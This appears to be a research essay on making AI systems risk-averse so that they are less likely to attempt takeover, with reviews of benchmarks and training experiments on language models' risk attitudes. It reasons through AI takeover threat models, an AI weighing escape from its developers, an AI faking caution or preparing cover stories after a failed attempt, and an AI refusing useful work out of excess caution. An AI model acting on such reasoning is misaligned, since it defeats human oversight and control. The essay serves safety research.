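An AI that is averse to catastrophes may also refuse useful work. Suppose an AI cares about producing safety research, and its worst outcome is that someone destroys all of that research. The AI might disobey any instruction that made this outcome even slightly more likely, however much research it could produce by following the instruction.

Payment can make the AI more willing to obey if the AI can use it to soften a catastrophe. Let s be the chance that the AI would receive its pay and be able to spend it if the catastrophe happened. If obeying raises the chance of catastrophe from c to d, the chance of a catastrophe in which the AI can't use its pay is d × (1 − s). Given a large enough payment, the AI obeys as long as that is less than c. It will accept up to a doubling of the risk if s is 50%, and up to a tenfold increase if s is 90%.

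This helps little when the initial risk is very low. An instruction that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million would multiply it by a thousand, so s would have to exceed 99.9%. Many people would take a one-in-a-million risk for a large benefit, but this AI might refuse. Thornley and MacAskill think the problem is smaller for an AI whose goal is to follow instructions within certain limits, because its worst outcome is some terrible act of disobedience, which it can usually avoid by obeying.

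### Rival bidders and threats

If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, other people or AIs might buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that developers can make public promises and build a record of paying, while an outsider's offer might be a trick or a test. If the AI thinks the developers' $394 has a 51% chance of arriving and an outsider's payment has at most a 50% chance, it prefers the $394 even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

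A bound on utility protects developers only while the AI trusts them more than outsiders. If the AI thinks an outsider is 60% likely to pay, an offer of $200 has an expected utility of about 0.52, which is higher than the developers' 0.50. A spy with a good reputation could therefore hire the AI for less than the developers pay.

Threats are harder to deal with, because the lack of a lower limit magnifies them. An outsider might threaten to make a million red paperclips and launch them into space unless the AI helps it seize power. With a = 0.01, the utility of that outcome is a negative number with 4,343 digits. Suppose the AI thinks the outsider has a two-in-a-million chance of carrying out the threat if the AI refuses, and a one-in-a-million chance if it helps. If nothing else affects the risk of red paperclips, the AI will help.

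Developers have an advantage because they can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can. An outsider that couldn't tell whether the AI had obeyed would be about as likely to carry out its threat either way, so the AI would have little reason to give in. Developers could also reward the AI for reporting threats, and send it so many fake threats that it learned to suspect every threat.

But in the example the AI needs to see only a tiny difference between the two risks, and no reward would make the outcome less bad if the outsider also destroyed the Earth. Developers could make threats of their own, but they would have to be willing to create the things their AI most hates. The danger is smaller if the AI cares only about its own wealth, because it can't lose more than everything it has.

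The developers are a risk to the AI, since they could break their promises or go bankrupt. Over a long enough time, staying with them might look riskier than one attempt to escape. This risk may not matter much if the AI can spend its wages as it earns them. At $10 a day it earns $400 in 40 days, and it cares relatively little about anything beyond that. An AI that wanted to keep its savings safe for centuries would be harder to satisfy.

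### Would a clever AI stop being cautious?

Most people would think it foolish to choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. An intelligent AI might agree and decide to become less cautious. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an agent with CARA utility satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the usual money pumps can't exploit it. It also has no reason to start taking risks just because it will face many similar choices.

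For example, suppose the AI can win $200 or lose $100 on a fair coin toss. With a = 0.01, it refuses, because the loss matters more to it than the gain. It would also refuse to play 100 times, even though it would win $5,000 on average and have less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money overall. For an agent with CARA utility, the effects of independent gambles multiply, so if one toss lowers its expected utility, a hundred lower it far more. Agents with some other kinds of risk aversion would reject one toss but accept a hundred, and might therefore conclude that they should act as if they were risk-neutral.

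This shows that the AI's preferences are consistent, but not that it will keep them. It might change them to get better deals, since a visibly bolder agent can demand a larger share from its rivals. Real AIs can also only approximate CARA, so someone may be able to exploit their mistakes. But an AI would have the same problem with any other utility function too complex to follow exactly, so its mistakes wouldn't be a good reason to give up caution.

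### Does caution only delay the attempt?

Some critics think that risk aversion would mainly affect the timing of an AI's takeover attempt. A risk-neutral AI might attack while its chances were still poor. An AI with a = 0.01 and a secure salary worth $800 would wait until it was more than 99.97% sure of winning, so its first attempt would almost certainly succeed.

A failed attempt could also benefit everyone else. If a risk-neutral AI attacks with a 1% chance of success, people will very likely defeat it and learn that the danger is real. If governments then slowed AI development, or developers found what had gone wrong, a later takeover might be less likely. On this view, people might be safer with AIs that attack early despite poor odds than with AIs that wait for a better chance.

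One reply is that a 1% chance of losing everything is a large risk to take for a warning. Another is that the attempts that got furthest would be the most convincing, but also the most likely to succeed. Even a serious attempt might not persuade people, who could dismiss it as a malfunction or one company's mistake. The AI might have prepared an innocent explanation in case the attempt failed, or the company might keep the incident secret.

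A risk-averse AI could provide evidence of its goals more safely. Anyone with access to it could give it money, promise that it would face no punishment, and tell it to donate the money to a particular charity. If it bought paperclips instead, that would be good evidence that it had goals of its own. But people would probably take this less seriously than an attempt to seize power. Cautious AIs might also be too suspicious to accept this or any other offer.

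If the offers worked, people would get useful research as well as evidence. I would expect the research to matter more if it helped them build AIs they could trust before any AI became sure of winning.

However, a risk-averse AI could decide that an immediate bid for power was safer than waiting if it expected other AIs to appear within weeks and seize whatever they could. Developers might be impatient too. A company that found its AI accepting money to reveal its real goals might take the AI out of use and retrain it until it stopped accepting. This might improve the AI's goals, or it might only teach the AI to hide them better.

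## What tests show about people and language models

No finite set of choices can show whether a utility function has an upper limit. As with training, two utility curves can agree on every prize offered and differ on larger ones. Tests can show how the utility curve bends across the prizes offered and whether any single curve fits the choices, but any claim about larger prizes is a guess.

### People and real money

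In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested how people's caution changes with the stakes. Each participant made ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the safer gamble four times and then switches. Participants took it about five times on average. When the prizes were 90 times as large, with a top prize of $346.50, they took it about seven times. When the large prizes were hypothetical, people chose much as they had for small sums.

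Other economists objected that everyone had faced the small prizes first, which might have affected their later choices. Holt and Laury repeated the experiment with people who each saw only one size of prize, and those offered larger real prizes still chose more cautiously.

Economists often describe choices like these with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which an agent takes the same gambles over fractions of its wealth however rich it is. If w is wealth and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, then

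u(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln w if γ = 1.

When γ is below 1, the exponent is positive and utility grows without limit. The logarithm has no limit either. When γ is above 1, utility is a negative number that gets closer to zero as wealth grows but never reaches it. So under CRRA, utility is bounded above exactly when the coefficient exceeds 1. (It then has no lower limit, because it falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero.)

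A bet in which a fair coin flip either doubles or halves an agent's wealth separates the two cases. An agent with a coefficient below 1 accepts the bet, one with a coefficient of 1 is indifferent, and one with a higher coefficient refuses.

The table gives the takeover threshold for an agent that has 10^38 units of resources and would have 10^50 after a victory or one after a defeat.

| Coefficient | Utility of w units | Upper limit | Takeover threshold |
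|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2√w | none | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 10 × w^0.1 | none | 6.3% |
| 1 | ln w | none | 76% |
| 1.1 | −10 / w^0.1 | 0 | 99.985% |
| 2 | −1 / w | 0 | almost 100% |

Small changes in the coefficient of relative risk aversion matter greatly near 1, and estimates for people fall on both sides of that value. In Holt and Laury's experiment, five safe choices imply a coefficient between about 0.15 and 0.41, and seven imply one between about 0.68 and 0.97. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova's 2022 meta-analysis of 92 studies put the average at about 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance research, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates.

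Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), multiplying every prize by 90 should not have changed people's choices. It did, so Holt and Laury fitted a different utility curve, which has an upper limit. On that curve, $346.50 gives about 88% of the maximum possible utility, so the person it describes would take $346.50 for sure over an 87% chance of any fortune, however large. Hardly anyone would do that, so although the curve fits choices over a few hundred dollars, it can't reliably predict choices over millions.

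The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this problem is general. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich they were. If they have CARA utility, their coefficient must be at least about 0.0009, so they would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, whatever the prize. Many people would turn down the small bet but risk the $1,000 for a large enough prize. Their caution over small sums probably doesn't come from a single utility curve for lifetime wealth, so it is weak evidence of how they would gamble for a universe.

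### How language models bet

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested language models in a similar way in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds of a larger or smaller amount, and varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent. In one test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, an average of 10. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a model that chooses the gamble over nine tokens but accepts ten scores about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral.

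The older models could usually work out the expected value too, but they more often chose against it because of details in a story. Among choices that followed the expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's explanations ignored the story altogether, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. A model's explanation may not reveal why it chose as it did, but these explanations fit the choices, since several newer models give nearly the same answer to a question about farming or medicine as to a bare gamble with the same numbers.

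Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the main exception. It was more cautious than the other leading models, and its caution depended on the subject and on who would benefit. It valued the gamble at 9.48 tokens when choosing for another AI, 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. It was also the least stable of the four models compared on this point. Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as the most stable, but their scores measure spread, so a higher score means less stability. Across repeated runs, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the others. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time shifted its answer by 1.46 tokens but didn't change theirs.

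In another test, the gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average payout, and that average rose from $10 to $10 million. The risk premium is the percentage of the average payout that a model would give up to avoid the gamble. The last column below gives the CRRA coefficients that would produce those premiums in an agent with no other wealth.

| Agent | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Matching CRRA coefficients |
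|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 and 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 and 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 and 1.9 |
| CARA with a = 0.01 | 1% | 50% | not constant |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

At $10 million, Opus 5 and Gemini are just on the bounded side of the line and GPT-5.6 is on the unbounded side. But the coefficients change with the stakes, so no model in the table has constant relative risk aversion, and other curves fit the same answers. For example, a CARA curve with a coefficient of about 0.00000013 also gives a 15% premium at $10 million. An agent with that curve would prefer a 51% chance of about $31 million to a 50% chance of the universe. If the curve were a straight line above $15 million, the agent would need the 51% chance to be for about 98% of the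 universe.

The leading models became more cautious as the prizes grew, even though the prizes were hypothetical, whereas people in Holt and Laury's experiment did so only when the money was real. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying what people do with real money, or that training them to behave well makes them more careful when more is at stake. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng offer some support for the second explanation in *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025). They studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk.

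One scenario in the Rethink Priorities benchmark relates more closely to control. A model must choose between a guaranteed number of decisions per 100 that it can make without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were offered a guaranteed 34, compared it with the average of 45, and chose the gamble.

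The benchmark counts Opus 5's choice as extreme risk aversion. If its explanation is accurate, it chose that way because it didn't want the prize, not out of caution. That would be safer than caution, because an agent that doesn't want total victory won't gamble for it at any odds. The other two models may have been trying to maximise the only number in the question, so their choices don't show that they want autonomy.

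Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their comparisons. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first but 1% of the time when the guarantee came first, so it was probably reacting to the wording.

### Is there a stable attitude to measure?

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, looked for a consistent attitude to risk, something like a personality trait. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing money. Each participant rated the danger and then chose how to act. Having both answers makes it possible to distinguish an agent that overlooks a danger from one that sees and accepts it.

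Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The agreement among the five is weaker evidence of a consistent order because it leaves out the one model that disagreed. With Grok 4 included, the ranking in the drone task correlated only weakly with the rankings in the other two, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The models also covered a much narrower range than the people did.

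This is consistent with the changes Rethink Priorities found between subjects. Opus 5 could be more cautious about pensions than about tokens and still rank as more cautious than GPT-5.6 on both. But a ranking shows only which of two models is more likely to gamble, and both might accept a one-in-a-million chance of victory.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models pairs of lotteries to choose between, then fitted many kinds of utility function, including CRRA and CARA, to the choices. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of one Llama model but only 60% for a reasoning model from DeepSeek, where guessing would get about half right. The DeepSeek model may have no stable preferences of this kind, or it may follow a rule that none of the functions can express.

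Instructions also changed a model's attitude to risk. On a 13-question test of risk tolerance, one Qwen model scored about 16 when told to be cautious and 45 when told to be aggressive. These scores fall in the test's lowest and highest categories. An AI that seems careful in a laboratory may be much less careful when its operator tells it to beat the competition.

### Do models stop when they have enough?

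One-off bets can't show whether an agent stops once it reaches a target. In BioBlue, a 2025 set of tests, Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose asked language models to keep quantities near set levels over many steps. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later pushed a quantity ever higher, as if the target no longer existed. Once this started, they usually didn't recover.

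The model may have raised the number because it had just raised it several times, since a model's next step depends heavily on the text before it, including its own earlier moves. An insatiable agent might behave the same way. To tell a habit from a preference, we would need to test whether the model would give up something else to keep the number rising.

Overuse of a shared resource is even weaker evidence of insatiability. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) describes a simulation in which language models share a fishery for up to 12 months. All seven open models emptied it in the first month and gained a total of 20, when careful fishing could have gained 120. A competent agent that wanted as many fish as possible would have left some to breed. These models took too much because they planned badly, and stronger models sustained the fishery for longer.

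### Training on small bets

Thornley and MacAskill's plan to train AIs to have CARA utility works only if caution learned from small prizes extends to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger and told it to treat these sums as representing correspondingly large amounts of resources.

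Each question had a "Cooperate" option, which a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would choose, and a "Rebel" option with a larger average payout and a lower chance of winning. Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time at the highest stakes. The results after training depended on the method:

- **Supervised fine-tuning**, in which the model learns from worked answers, raised the rate to about 70%.
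- **Tie training**, in which some of those questions have two or more equally good answers, also raised it to about 70%.
- **Direct preference optimisation**, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 52%.
- **Activation steering**, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, raised it to 39%.

The caution extended far beyond the prizes used in training. But a 70% cooperation rate is too low for a safeguard. If each choice were independent, a model with that rate would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The failures might instead be concentrated in certain kinds of question, which developers could then look for. Zhang and colleagues agree that the method isn't yet reliable enough.

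### Training a cautious character

A model trained on worked answers may learn the format of the questions more than an attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, therefore described the agent they wanted in a short list that included the CARA formula and statements such as "I am content with enough". They showed the list to one copy of a model, then trained a second copy to answer like the first without seeing the list. The training questions were open-ended, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid one, and none resembled the gambles in the test.

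They wrote twelve versions of the list and trained four models on each. Simple statements about what the agent is like worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. The table compares the best version for each model with the best of three methods that trained on the test's own format. The middle columns average results across Zhang's medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last two columns average results across four new formats, such as a choice buried in a longer task or one the model makes by operating a tool.

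| Model | Untrained | Character training | Best other method | Character training, new formats | Best other method, new formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 69% | 89% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 43% | 95% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 66% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 89% | 75% | 83% |

The comparison slightly favours character training because it uses the best of twelve character-training attempts but only one attempt at each rival method. The Qwen models did much better in the new formats than in the original one, possibly because the original instructions told them to think briefly and return only a label, whereas in the new formats they could work through the arithmetic.

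The larger Gemma model became too cautious. When it could divide a budget between a sure return and a gamble, it put nothing into the gamble, although the right share for its target curve was usually about 13%. It also refused all 64 gambles that the target curve favours. It scored 100% in the three other new formats, but a model that had only learned to always take the safer option would have done the same. Such a model might cooperate when offered payment, or it might prefer a small theft that it was almost sure to get away with.

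As a side effect, character training made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The average rate of this preference rose from 33% to 72% for the larger Qwen model, and from 7% to 26% for the larger Gemma model. Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model to play an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection. That alone raised the Qwen model's rate to 53%, so much of its change may have nothing to do with risk. The keeper character didn't raise the Gemma model's rate.

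An impatient AI would have less reason to seize power, but people would have to pay it more for work that they can judge only years later.

The training hardly changed the models' answers about power. The larger Gemma model's average agreement with cautious statements about risk rose from 51% to 97%, but on a separate set of questions it picked the answer that counts as power-seeking 89% of the time both before and after training.

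### From a hypothetical bet to a real chance of control

In these tests, "Rebel" is a small chance of winning a large sum of money, and choosing it harms nobody. Untrained Qwen3-8B chose it about 98% of the time at the highest stakes, but that doesn't mean it would try to seize power 98% of the time. It might accept any lawful bet and still refuse to harm people. The tests measure how a model values larger prizes, which is only one factor in whether it would fight.

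The tests also leave out the very small chances that matter most for unbounded utility. The Rethink Priorities gambles all had even chances, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that calculates expected values at 50% might do the same at one in a trillion and stake everything, or it might treat such a small chance as zero. In a real bid for control, the model would also have to identify the opportunity, estimate the odds itself, and assign a value to victory. Its mistakes in doing so might matter more than its attitude to risk.

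An AI that wanted to rebel might also fake caution, while an AI with nothing to hide has little reason to appear reckless. Earlier studies that Mikaelson and colleagues cite found that, even without deception, what models say they would do poorly predicts what they do as agents. Developers therefore have some reason to worry if a model chooses risky gambles in a hypothetical test, but less reason to be reassured if it chooses cautiously.

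Real payments of the kind that Forethought recommends would allow a better test. Developers could offer an AI the same gambles with hypothetical money and with money it could spend, and see whether its choices matched. If they differed at $100, as people's choices do at a few hundred dollars, there would be little reason to trust its answers about hypothetical gambles with a universe at stake. If they matched, developers could raise the stakes, but only as far as they could afford.
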